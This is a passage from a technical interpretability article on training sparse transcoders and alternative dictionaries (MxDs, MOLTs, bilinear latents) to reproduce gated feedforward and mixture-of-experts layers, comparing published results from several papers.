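The other option is to predict $y$ before normalisation and let the model normalise the prediction. This preserves the sum over neurons, but an error in one part of the prediction rescales the rest. For example, suppose $y$ has length 1, with a component of 0.8 along one direction and 0.6 along an orthogonal one. If the prediction gets the first component right and misses the second, normalisation multiplies it by $1/0.8$, which makes the first component 25% too large.

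Neither Lieberum and colleagues nor Shabalin and Piotrowski report results for the same recipe trained on both targets. Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders had a much lower KL than the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder, which may be partly explained by the choice of target, the sparsity rule or the data. The comparison used held-out text from the corpus that Shabalin and Piotrowski had trained on.

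The target also affects Jacobian comparisons. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or latents that point along the gain vector dominate the result unless researchers first divide the Gemma Scope decoders by the gains of the second normalisation.

### Sparsity rules and starting scale

A JumpReLU threshold may help on a gated layer by keeping a latent off when the neuron it matches is only weakly active. With an ordinary ReLU, the latent that outputs $2s - 4$ to match a neuron near $s = g + u = 4$ is active whenever $s$ is above 2. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 turns it off below $s = 3$ and leaves its output above that point unchanged. TopK can also drop weak activations, depending on how active the other latents are on that token. No experiment has measured whether this difference matters more for gated layers than for plain ones.

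With both rules, training usually starts with a loose sparsity constraint and then tightens it. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK recipe, $k$ stays at 256 for the first 1,500 steps, falls to 32 by step 10,000 and stays there until step 15,000. A latent outside the top $k$ for a token gets no gradient from that token, so a large $k$ gives each latent more chances to learn. With 32,768 tokens per step and 262,144 latents, the average latent is active 32 times per step at the start and four times at the end. For JumpReLU, the equivalent schedule raises the sparsity penalty gradually from zero. Lieberum and colleagues do this over the first 10,000 steps, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do it over the whole run. Neither paper reports the same run without the schedule.

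JumpReLU has an additional setting, the width of the window around the threshold in which training uses an approximate gradient. In tests on autoencoders, Lieberum and colleagues found that a wide window gives good sparsity but less accurate reconstruction, and that the thresholds don't train at all if the window is too narrow.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used one codebase built for TopK and another built for JumpReLU, and also ran TopK in the JumpReLU codebase. The table compares the results at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 262,000 latents. A latent counts as active if it was on at least once in about 200,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

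| Codebase and rule | Active latents | Neuron features | Stable latents | Stable latents per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK codebase, TopK with $k = 64$ | 259,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 | 8% |
| JumpReLU codebase, TopK with $k = 64$ | 83,000 | 14,000 | 28,000 | 34% |
| JumpReLU codebase, JumpReLU with L0 near 30 | 202,000 | 13,000 | 67,000 | 33% |

The number of neuron features barely changes across the three rows. The number of active latents depends heavily on the codebase, and within the JumpReLU codebase, JumpReLU keeps more of them active than TopK. JumpReLU's set of stable latents is unusually large, but relative to the number of active latents (last column), it is no larger than TopK's in the same codebase. Something in the codebase other than the JumpReLU rule may therefore explain why JumpReLU's latents recur.

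One candidate is the starting length of the encoder rows. The TopK codebase starts each row at a length of about 0.58, whatever the dictionary width. The JumpReLU codebase starts rows at about a tenth of that length with 262,000 latents and a twentieth with a million. The same update rotates a short row much further than a long one, so the latents that learn early can change quickly and leave little for the others to reconstruct.

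Wider transcoders have more inactive latents. In the JumpReLU codebase, increasing the width from 524,000 to a million latents left the number of active JumpReLU latents at about 262,000. At a million, 66% of the latents that were not neuron features had decoders with near-zero norm, but none of the neuron features did. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the short initial rows combined with the sparsity penalty. The penalty can't be the whole cause, because TopK needs no such penalty and left even more latents inactive in the same codebase.

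Having more active latents isn't necessarily better, because many active latents in the TopK codebase barely move from their random starting directions. Such a latent can still lower the error a little, because training can fit its decoder to the remaining error on the tokens that activate it. When Shabalin and Piotrowski gave one JumpReLU run the longer starting rows, most of its active latents still turned well away from their starting directions. In that single run, then, the starting length alone didn't keep latents near their starting directions.

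The paper's table of FVU and KL doesn't include the team's own JumpReLU transcoders, so these experiments don't show which rule reproduces a gated layer more accurately.

### Starting from the layer's own neurons

If many encoders stay near their starting directions, it makes sense to choose them well. Shabalin and Piotrowski use neuron initialisation, which starts each encoder row at the effective encoder of a randomly chosen sign-split neuron. For a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dictionary of 262,144 latents has about 13 latents per sign-split neuron. Latents with identical encoders would receive identical updates and never separate, so the method adds 10% random noise. The decoders start at zero, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

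If a latent's decoder starts at zero, its encoder gets no gradient until the decoder moves. For one token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder is $-2z_i(y - \hat{y})$, so the decoder initially moves towards the average missing output on the tokens where the latent is active. If the latent uses a neuron's effective encoder, that average includes the neuron's output direction.

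At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of latents whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron was 11% after ordinary training and 92% after training with neuron initialisation. This mostly shows that training preserved the initial encoder weights. The corresponding share for decoders was 12% after ordinary training and 93% with neuron initialisation, which is more informative because the decoders started at zero.

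A cosine of 0.5 is a loose match, though. In a run with $k = 32$, 69% of latents did not count as neuron features when the encoder and decoder both needed a cosine above 0.6 with the same neuron. Many decoders must therefore have cosines just above 0.5 or match a different neuron from the encoder, unless the two sets of figures come from rather different runs.

Neuron initialisation also left fewer latents dead when $k$ was below 64. It raised the share of neuron features at every width and sparsity level that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, on both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B and in both codebases. It had a similar effect on an MoE layer. According to the paper, training also reached the same loss sooner. Final FVU was slightly worse, rising from 0.195 to 0.209, but KL improved, falling from 1.29 to 1.16. The paper reports these figures without error bars, so the differences could be partly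 noise.

### Tying latents to neurons throughout training

Neuron initialisation affects only where training starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried two methods that keep latents close to neurons for the whole run.

The first is the neuron feature transcoder (NFT), which assigns 16 latents to each sign-split neuron and allows them to be active only when the neuron is among the strongest in the layer. With $k = 32$, the selection on each token works as follows:

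1. The original gate and up matrices give every neuron's activation, and the 64 strongest neurons go through. Their latents make up 1,024 candidates.
2. Each neuron keeps its four most active latents, which leaves at most 256.
3. TopK keeps the 32 most active of those.

Each latent's encoder is a learned direction plus a learned multiple of its neuron's effective encoder. The 16 latents are meant to split a polysemantic neuron's activations into separate meanings.

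The design suits a gated layer because the real product determines which latents can be active. At $(g, u) = (4, 0)$, the neuron's activation is zero, so all its NFT latents stay off, whereas an ordinary transcoder needs latents that cancel each other. The drawback is that a single input direction no longer determines whether a latent is active. The links between latents still show how strongly one affects another while both are on, but they don't predict whether the later one will be on.

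The second method adds a term to the loss, the sparse neuron reconstruction loss (SNRL). At each training step, it finds the four neurons that best match latent $j$, a set $S_j$, judging by encoder and decoder together. It then rewards the latent for being close to a mixture of them:

$$-\lambda \sum_j \left[\cos\!\Big(e_j, \sum_{i \in S_j} s^{\text{enc}}_{ji}\, n_i\Big) + \cos\!\Big(d_j, \sum_{i \in S_j} s^{\text{dec}}_{ji}\, w_i\Big)\right].$$

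Here $n_i$ is a neuron's effective encoder, $w_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$, each $s$ is the cosine similarity between the latent and the neuron on that side, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Training starts from neuron initialisation.

The table gives the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Version | FVU | KL | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, $k = 32$ | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 |
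| Neuron initialisation, $k = 32$ | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| NFT, $k = 32$ | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| SNRL, $k = 32$ | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Random start, $k = 64$ | 0.166 | 0.77 | 0.276 |

Compared with a random start, NFT raises the FVU by 0.026 and SNRL raises it by 0.018. NFT had 327,680 latents and the others had 262,144, so with equal numbers of latents its FVU increase may be a little larger. NFT still lowers the KL, but hardly more than neuron initialisation does, and SNRL raises it. These differences are small compared with the effect of doubling $k$.

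Both methods brought latents closer to neurons. Neuron features accounted for more than 60% of activations with either method, compared with about 30% for neuron initialisation. But SNRL moved latents towards one neuron and away from the others, instead of producing the mixtures it was designed for. When an ordinary latent was active, its closest neuron was among the layer's 128 strongest 64% of the time, and at least one of its second, third and fourth closest neurons was among them 77% of the time. With SNRL, the first figure rose to 71% and the second fell to 57%.

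Neither method made the latents easier to explain as combinations of neurons. In a test on 50 neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped each neuron's activations by which latent was on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to match a passage to one of two groups after seeing only what activates the four other neurons closest to each group. It was right 73% of the time for the ordinary transcoder, 66% for SNRL, 63% for neuron initialisation and 60% for NFT. It was right 76% of the time when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the activations without a transcoder.

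Only the latents of the selected neurons matter, so the NFT could in theory reduce the encoder's computation about 160-fold, but reading the weights from memory limits the practical speedup to about twofold.

### A recipe for a dense gated layer

The table lists reasonable defaults, with "customary" for steps that researchers use but have not compared with an alternative on a gated layer.

| Step | Status | Evidence on gated layers |
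|---|---|---|
| Use 10 or more latents per neuron | Tested | At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with a closely matching decoder rose from 78% at 32,000 latents to 93% at 256,000, then levelled off |
| Read the input after normalisation, with the gains folded in | Customary | The algebra supports it, but no one has reported a comparison |
| In Gemma models, predict the output before the second normalisation if the aim is to compare latents with neurons | Customary | No controlled comparison of the two targets |
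| Add a skip connection, and report KL with and without it | Partly tested | Skip transcoders beat autoencoders on two gated models, but the comparison with plain transcoders used an ungated one |
| Use TopK with $k$ of 32 to 64, and lower $k$ gradually from 256 | Customary | No run without the schedule, and no controlled comparison of accuracy with JumpReLU |
| Keep the starting length of encoder rows the same at every width | Partly tested | Far more latents stay active, but the codebases also differ in other ways |
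| Start encoders at the neurons' effective encoders and decoders at zero | Tested | Fewer dead latents at low $k$ and lower KL, with slightly higher FVU |
| Leave out NFT and SNRL unless the aim is to study single neurons | Tested on one layer | Higher FVU, and little or no gain in KL over neuron initialisation |

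## Would a dictionary that multiplies do better?

A ReLU latent can only approximate a product, so researchers have tried building replacement layers from units that multiply. Some apply a whole matrix to the input when a sparse gate is open. Others multiply two projections of the input. Replacement layers with matrix units copy feedforward layers much more accurately than transcoders do, but at least part of the gain comes from dense computation that the usual count of active units leaves out.

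### A sparse choice among full-size matrices

The output of a transcoder with $k$ active latents is a combination of only $k$ directions on any one token. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, argue that this is too restrictive, and propose a Mixture of Decoders (MxD) instead:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\,W_n\,h.$$

The vector $h$ holds the hidden units of an ordinary dense feedforward layer with the same width as the layer the MxD replaces. Each $W_n$ is a full-size output matrix, and TopK keeps $K$ of the $N$ coefficients $a_n$ for each token. The paper calls these matrices experts, but they are sublayers of the MxD and are unrelated to the routed experts of an MoE model.

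Storing the matrices separately would be impossible. In Llama 3.2 3B, the output has 3,072 entries and the layer has 8,192 neurons, so one matrix has 25 million entries and the 86,015 sublayers in the paper's version would need 2.16 trillion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore write each matrix as

$$W_n = \operatorname{diag}(c_n)\,D,$$

where all the sublayers share $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$ that rescales the entries of the output. A new sublayer then costs only 6,144 numbers, half for $c_n$ and half for the direction that determines $a_n$. If $c_n$ has no zeros, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, and the trained matrices had 99% of the maximum possible rank.

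With this factorisation, the sum reduces to

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot (D\,h).$$

Suppose the dense part $Dh$ is $(3, 2)$ and two sublayers are active, one with $a = 1$ and $c = (1, 1)$, the other with $a = 0.5$ and $c = (-2, 4)$. The combined scaling is $(0, 3)$ and the output is $(0, 6)$. For a gated layer, only $h$ changes, becoming $\mathrm{SiLU}(E_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (E_{\text{up}}x)$.

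Oldfield and colleagues tested MxDs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, the only one of the four with gated layers. They trained 108 replacement layers on 480 million tokens each, including TopK transcoders and the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues, which add a linear path from input to output. On Llama, the transcoder had 98,304 latents, or 12 per neuron, to match the MxD's 604 million parameters. On all four models and at every $K$, replacing the layer with an MxD gave a lower next-token loss than replacing it with either kind of transcoder. At the smallest values of $K$, the MxD's reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than the transcoder's.

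In an ablation on Llama, Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with gated hidden units to MxDs whose hidden units applied a GELU or ReLU to one projection. The gated version's error was almost ten times smaller. The target and the rest of the design were the same, so this is good evidence that a replacement copies a gated layer better when it can multiply two projections, at least when its hidden units are dense.

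### How much does the dense part do?

The formula for the MxD also shows a problem with the comparison, which is that $K$ doesn't count the neurons in the MxD's dense part. If one sublayer had $a_n = 1$ on every token and a $c_n$ of all ones, the MxD would just be the dense layer $Dh$. It could then copy the original layer exactly with a single active unit, and nobody would understand the layer any better. In the Llama MxD, the dense part has 8,192 neurons and 75 million weights, as many weights as the layer it copies.

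The results suggest that the dense part accounts for much of the MxD's performance. Trained MxDs develop a shared sublayer that performs a common base transformation, and the loss hardly depends on $K$. In another test, Oldfield and colleagues kept the dense hidden units but limited the sublayers to low-rank matrices. The loss rose but stayed far below that of transcoders. An MxD without a shared sublayer did only slightly worse, but its other vectors $c_n$ could still have a large component in common. Training the dense layer without any sublayers would be a better control.

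The transcoders may also have been undertrained. Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on about 8 billion tokens, roughly 17 times as many as were used here. Training on fewer tokens probably hurts a transcoder more than an MxD, because a transcoder latent learns only from the tokens that activate it, while an MxD's dense part learns from every token.

The sublayers do respond to recognisable kinds of text. Oldfield and colleagues looked for single units that could predict labels such as a news article's topic or a review's sentiment. On 24 such tasks, MxD sublayers did about as well as transcoder latents, and on ten tasks about surnames they did slightly worse on average. Steering the model with the first 100 units of each dictionary also gave similar results, as judged by two language models. These tests show that the gates are selective, but provide little evidence about what the matrices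 behind them compute.

### A gated student with the same architecture

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained something close to the missing control, though on a different model. They trained gated layers of several widths to imitate the one at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. Each is in effect an MxD without sublayers. The widest had 10,240 neurons, as many as the original, and each of the others was half as wide as the next widest. They trained all of them on about 330 million tokens.

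The table shows how many of the original neurons had a student neuron whose encoder and decoder both matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the paper's percentages. The last column is the probability that a recovered neuron has a higher mean squared activation than an unrecovered one.

| Neurons in the student | Original neurons recovered | Approximate number | Number relative to the student's width | AUC of mean squared activation |
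|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 7,430 | 73% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 2,890 | 56% | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 650 | 25% | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 90 | 7% | 0.94 |

The FVU rose only from 0.023 for the widest student to 0.152 for the narrowest. The narrowest student had room to copy the 1,280 most active neurons, but it copied only about 90 neurons, and nearly all of its own neurons match nothing in the original. The neurons it recovered were almost always among the more active ones. At a stricter threshold of 0.9, even the widest student recovered only 52.2% of the neurons.

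The student can produce roughly the right output without copying a particular neuron, by using a combination of others. Neuron 4300 in the original layer is active on opening parentheses in asides. In the student with 2,560 neurons, no neuron's weights have a cosine above 0.26 with neuron 4300's. One student neuron does detect opening parentheses before citations, but it pushes the output the wrong way along neuron 4300's direction. Most of the correct push comes from other punctuation neurons. The largest contribution comes from a neuron that responds to em dashes, and neuron 4300 is among the original layer's 32 strongest on 87 of the 100 tokens where that student neuron is most active.

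To see how common this is, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how far the output shifts along a neuron's direction on tokens where the neuron is among the 32 strongest. They counted a neuron as represented if a student preserved at least 70% of this shift. The student with 2,560 neurons represented 7% of the original neurons without copying their weights, and both represented and copied another 9% under a looser matching rule. The measure is imperfect. A regression on the student's neurons explained 62% of the variance in the activations of the neurons that the student represented without copying, and 53% for comparable neurons that it neither copied nor represented.

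So a copy with a matching architecture may not recover the layer's mechanism, however low its error. This applies especially to MxDs, because any neuron-level mechanism is inside their dense part. The narrowest student also shows how easily dense gated units achieve a low FVU. It has about 10 million weights, compared with 1.3 billion in the Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 22, yet its FVU is close to the transcoder's 0.156. This comparison is rough, because the two figures are for different layers and the transcoder's target is the output after normalisation.

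### Mixtures of low-rank transforms

An alternative is to remove the shared dense part and give every unit its own small matrix. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, present preliminary results for a design they call a MOLT, developed at Anthropic at about the same time as MxDs:

$$\mathrm{MOLT}(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The nonlinearity $\phi$ turns on transform $t$ when $x$ has a large enough component along $e_t$. The matrix $V_t$ reads $r$ directions of $x$, and $U_t$ writes a combination of $r$ output directions, so the transform has rank $r$. As with a transcoder, a sparsity penalty keeps most transforms off.

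Lindsey and colleagues wanted a less fragmented description of the computation. In earlier work on arithmetic, they had found that transcoders learn separate latents for individual sums, such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". These latents act as a lookup table, which gives the right answers but misses any geometric structure the model uses to represent numbers. A transform can apply one operation to many inputs.

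This form suits gated layers well. If $r = 1$, $\phi$ is ReLU, $e_t$ is a neuron's gate row, $V_t$ its up row and $U_t$ its column of the down projection, then the transform computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\,u$ and writes it in the neuron's output direction. At $(g, u) = (2,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$, this gives 4, 3 and 0, compared with 3.52, 2.86 and 0 for the SwiGLU neuron. At $(4,0)$, its slopes in $g$ and $u$ are 0 and 4, close to the neuron's 0 and 3.93, so a single unit captures a slope that an ordinary transcoder can miss entirely. Oldfield and colleagues observe that the hidden units of any gated layer are a mixture of rank-one linear maps.

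However, the transforms in actual MOLTs are much larger. For every transform of rank 512, the best mix that Lindsey and colleagues found has two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. A transform of rank 32 could combine 32 gated neurons, but only if their gates all opened together, because it has a single gate. Each neuron in a real gated layer has its own gate row, so it's unclear how well neurons can be grouped like this.

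On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had a much lower error than transcoders with the same L0 and number of parameters. Even the smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The transcoders' error seemed to level off at the largest size, about 10 million latents, though Lindsey and colleagues caution that poor tuning may be responsible.

Comparing by L0 favours MOLTs, because one transform counts the same as one latent. A transform of rank $r$ has about as many weights as $r$ latents, so the smallest MOLT would have had around 3,800 transforms where a transcoder of the same size had 310,000 latents. The average rank is 83, so if all the transforms were active equally often, a MOLT with an L0 of 50 would use as many weights on each token as a transcoder with about 4,100 active latents. The figure is probably higher, because high-rank transforms tend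 to be active more often. Comparing the two at equal numbers of active weights would show whether transforms are more efficient or just larger.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians, this time on the 18-layer research model from their circuit-tracing work. At the same L0, the MOLTs' slopes matched the original layer's substantially better than the transcoders' did. The transcoders' scores also got worse as they grew, while the MOLTs' were more stable. Rank explains at least part of this. With $\phi$ as ReLU and $h_t = e_t \cdot x - b_t$, the Jacobian is

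$$J(x) = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} U_t\left[h_t V_t + (V_t x)\,e_t^{\top}\right],$$

and its rank can be as high as the sum of the active transforms' ranks. With 47 active transforms of rank 32, the limit is 1,504 instead of 47. Comparing each score with the best possible score for its rank would show whether the MOLTs had any further advantage.

Anthropic has not published the architecture of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it's unclear how much of this evidence concerns gated layers.

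### Latents that are products

A bilinear latent multiplies two projections and has no activation function. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, latent $j$ has the value

$$z_j = (l_j \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x) = x^{\top} l_j\, r_j^{\top} x,$$

which is a quadratic form, meaning a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, $\tfrac{1}{2}(l_j r_j^{\top} + r_j l_j^{\top})$, affects the value. If $l_j$ and $r_j$ are equally long, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie along $l_j + r_j$ and $l_j - r_j$. For a neuron whose gate and up rows are equally long, these are its two effective encoders. This is the difference of two squares in matrix form.

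A sum of bilinear latents is also a quadratic form, so researchers can study combinations of latents directly from the weights. In later work on Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues found a latent that is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. They also trained autoencoders with different constraints on the shape of the latents. Like the gated students, these autoencoders agreed overall but differed in their parts, recovering the same subspace of the input with different dictionary entries.

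Their argument that squared latents are naturally sparse is less convincing. They show that, for random unit-length inputs in 1,024 dimensions, a squared projection exceeds 0.5 about $10^{56}$ times less often than the projection itself. But a squared projection exceeds 0.5 only when the projection is above 0.71 or below $-0.71$, so a linear latent with a threshold of 0.71 would be active half as often as the squared one.

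Both papers train bilinear latents in autoencoders, not transcoders. The autoencoders reconstruct all the pairwise products of the input's entries, which is practical only with an algebraic shortcut. A transcoder would be simpler to train in that respect, since its target is an ordinary vector. The harder problem is that a bilinear latent has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is about 5.7 at $(g,u) = (3,2)$ and 0.28 at $(-3,-2)$, whereas the plain product is 6 at both. Bilinear latents would suit a gated layer with no activation function, but to copy a SwiGLU neuron they need a way to distinguish an open gate from a shut one.

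One way to see how much of a gated neuron a quadratic function can capture is to find the best polynomial approximation by least squares, as Belrose and Rigg do. This requires the layer's average output and the covariance of the output with each input entry or product of entries. If the inputs are normally distributed, each of these quantities reduces to integrals over a single variable, which for a gated unit is the gate value.

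For an idealised SwiGLU neuron with independent standard normal $g$ and $u$, the best quadratic fit is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u \;\approx\; 0.207\,u + 0.5\,g\,u.$$

The second coefficient is exactly one half, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-g) = g$. The fit replaces the SiLU curve with the straight line $0.207 + 0.5g$. It explains $(0.207^2 + 0.5^2)/0.356$, or about 82%, of the neuron's variance, while the linear term alone explains 12%. With a GELU gate, the fit explains about 78%. A plain product therefore accounts for most of the variance that a linear map misses in this neuron.

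The fit is worst when the neuron activates strongly. At $(3,2)$, for example, it gives 3.4 instead of 5.7. The fit is also poor at $(-3,2)$, where the gate is nearly shut, giving $-2.6$ instead of $-0.28$. Strong activations are rare under a normal distribution, so they have little effect on the explained variance.

Belrose and Rigg's quadratic fits explained over 95% of the output variance, but the network they tested was an ungated digit classifier. Even there, the exact solution for a realistic mixture of inputs would have taken too much computation, so they started from a simpler fit and improved it by gradient descent. A general quadratic approximation of one Gemma 3 4B layer would have 8.4 billion coefficients, compared with the layer's 79 million weights. It also isn't a dictionary, because nothing makes its terms sparse.

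### What a richer unit costs

A transcoder latent is easy to describe because it reads one direction and writes one direction. The table compares it with the other units for a layer whose input and output have 2,560 entries, as in Gemma 3 4B. The weight counts come from the formulas, and the bilinear row assumes a transcoder version with a separate decoder.

| Unit | Weights per unit | Trained to copy a feedforward layer? | Effect of an earlier latent on the unit or through it |
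|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU latent | 5,120 | Yes | Fixed while the unit is active |
| Bilinear latent | 7,680 | No, only as an autoencoder | Depends on which other latents are active |
| MOLT transform, rank 32 to 512 | 166,400 to 2.6 million | Yes | Fixed by the weights up to the gate's value |
| MxD sublayer | 5,120, plus a shared dense layer | Yes | Passes through every neuron of the dense layer |

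Bilinear latents keep some of the fixed links that make transcoders useful for tracing circuits, but the links connect pairs. If earlier latents with activations $z_i$ and decoders $d_i$ add up to $x$, the bilinear latent's value is

$$\sum_{i,k} z_i z_k\,(l \cdot d_i)(r \cdot d_k).$$

The weights determine the strength of each pair. But with 47 active latents in an earlier layer, there are 1,128 pairs (counting each latent paired with itself) instead of 47 links. No latent has a fixed effect, because its contribution depends on the others.

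For a MOLT, the contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later unit with encoder $e_j$, by way of transform $t$, is

$$\phi(h_t)\,z_i\,\left(e_j^{\top} U_t V_t\, d_i\right).$$

The factor in brackets depends only on the weights. But latent $i$ may also help open the gate, and the formula omits this effect if the gate's value is held constant. Lindsey and colleagues compare transforms to attention heads, which carry information between representations without being representations themselves, so they pair MOLTs with sparse autoencoders that supply the features on either side, and label each link in an attribution graph with the transforms that carried it.

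People can usually tell when a transform is active, but not what it does. Some transforms have clear triggers, such as full stops or Spanish text. When Lindsey and colleagues ranked the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, the results were hard to interpret, probably because of the same interference that affects transcoder weights. Attribution graphs for particular prompts worked better and showed some interpretable computations. But many links ran through transforms triggered by common words such as "is", and some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

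MxDs are weakest at circuit tracing. A sublayer's output is $a_n\,c_n \odot (Dh)$, so tracing how an earlier latent affects it requires following that latent through thousands of gated neurons, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. An MxD is better suited to finding or steering broad types of text than to explaining how a layer computes its output.

A rank-one transform is the simplest unit that could closely copy a gated neuron. It reads two directions and writes one, and an earlier latent affects it through two fixed dot products, one with the gate direction and one with the up direction. The size of the effect still depends on the current gate and up values, but a graph could display those two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that mixed ranks worked better than a single rank for the same number of parameters, but comparing reconstruction error at a given L0 favours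 large units. A wide, sparse dictionary of rank-one units would be a fairer test of whether multiplication itself helps. The test would also need to check that the units recur with a different random seed, since results from the gated students show that the right form of unit isn't enough to find the right units.

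## Can one dictionary cover a whole mixture-of-experts layer?

Researchers can train a transcoder on an MoE layer as they would on a dense one, to predict the layer's summed output $y$ from its input $x$. The transcoder receives only $x$, but its output has to reflect which experts ran and how much weight each had. Routing therefore adds a third factor to the products that already make gated layers hard to copy. In a test on a layer with 131,584 neurons, a transcoder trained in the usual way represented only about a quarter of them.

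### One wide layer with three factors

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feedforward layer. They multiply each expert's hidden units by its router weight, join the results into one long vector, and place the experts' output matrices side by side. The router weight is zero for every expert the router did not select, so most of the vector is zero on any one token.

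Their experts apply a nonlinearity to a single projection, but the same rewriting works for gated experts. For neuron $j$ of expert $e$, let $g_{ej}$ and $u_{ej}$ be the gate and up values and $w_{ej}$ the column of the down projection. The routed experts' output is

$$y = \sum_{e}\sum_{j} p_e(x)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_{ej})\,u_{ej}\,w_{ej},$$

where the sum runs over all the experts. A shared expert's neurons join the same sum, with the coefficient $c(x)$ in place of $p_e(x)$.

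Each neuron still writes in one fixed direction. Of the three factors that scale its contribution, the gate and up values each come from one projection of $x$, but the router weight depends on several at once. If $r_e$ is the router's vector for expert $e$ and the router rescales the chosen weights to sum to one, a selected expert has the weight

$$p_e(x) = \frac{\exp(r_e\cdot x)}{\sum_{f\in S(x)}\exp(r_f\cdot x)}.$$

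A neuron with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ has an activation of about 5.7. It contributes about 1.7 along its output direction if its expert's router weight is 0.3, about 0.29 if the weight is 0.05, and nothing if the router does not select its expert. A latent that reads only up plus gate has the same activation in all three cases.

How much does a latent lose by ignoring the router? Consider only the tokens on which the neuron would have one particular activation, and let the latent contribute the same amount on all of them. The best choice is the average contribution, which explains a share

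$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[p_e])^2}{\mathbb{E}[p_e^2]}$$

of the neuron's mean squared contribution. If the router selects the expert on a fraction $q$ of these tokens, always with the same weight, the share is simply $q$. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, where the router picks 8 of 256 experts, the average expert runs on about 3% of tokens. If routing were unrelated to the neuron's input direction, the latent would therefore explain only about 3%. If the direction were present only when the expert runs, $q$ would be 1 and the latent wouldn't need to detect selection at all. Variation in the router weight would still matter. If the weight were 0.05 half the time and 0.35 the other half, the share would fall to $0.64q$.

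The true $q$ is probably well above chance. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) cites work showing that routers and their experts become geometrically coupled during training, so an expert's neurons may tend to read directions that also raise its router score. Anyone with the model's weights could measure $q$ neuron by neuron, which would be useful to do before training a dictionary.

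### Detecting direction and selection together

A good latent for such a neuron should be active only when the neuron's direction is strongly present and the router has selected its expert. One way to combine the two conditions is to add the router score to what the latent reads. Let $t = g+u$, and suppose the latent should have the value $t - 2$ (for $t$ above 2) when the expert runs and zero when it doesn't. Suppose also that the expert's router score $s$ is 3 whenever the router selects it and 1 otherwise, and that $t$ never exceeds 8. Then a single latent does the job:

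$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t + 3s - 11).$$

At $s = 3$ this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2)$. At $s = 1$ it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-8)$, which is always zero.

The latent gives wrong values when router scores vary continuously, as real ones do. At $s = 4$ its value is $t + 1$, so it is active even when $t$ is zero. A higher router score should multiply the neuron's contribution, so an inactive neuron should stay at zero. The latent can't reproduce this because it can only add the score to its other inputs.

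Whether an expert is selected also depends on the other experts' scores. Suppose the router keeps the top two of four experts, whose scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The expert with score 1 runs. If the third expert's score rises from 0 to 1.5, the expert with score 1 drops out, although its own score hasn't changed. If all four scores rise by 10 instead, neither the selection nor the rescaled weights change. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent compares one projection of $x$ with a fixed threshold, while the score an expert needs for selection varies from token to token. The latent can cancel a shift shared by all the scores by using the expert's score minus the average score, which is also a single projection of $x$, but it still can't determine whether one other expert's score is high enough to displace that expert.

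A latent can compare two particular experts exactly, because the difference between their scores is $(r_e - r_f)\cdot x$. But to be in the top 8 of 128, an expert has to outscore at least 120 of the other 127. To apply that rule directly, a network would have to make 127 comparisons, count how many the expert wins, and then use the count to switch the expert's neurons on. A transcoder has no second hidden layer in which to use the count. It could approximate the result with many latents, but that would make it less sparse.

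TopK transcoders do have a cutoff that changes from token to token, since a latent must be among the $k$ largest to be active. That cutoff depends on the other latents' values, not on the router's scores, so it need not change when the router's cutoff does.

A latent that includes the router score may also fail the test for neuron features, even if it accounts for routing well. The encoder of the latent above is $w_u + w_g + 3r_e$. If the three vectors are orthogonal and equally long, its cosine similarity with the neuron's effective encoder $w_u + w_g$ is only 0.43.

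### Why one latent per selection isn't necessary

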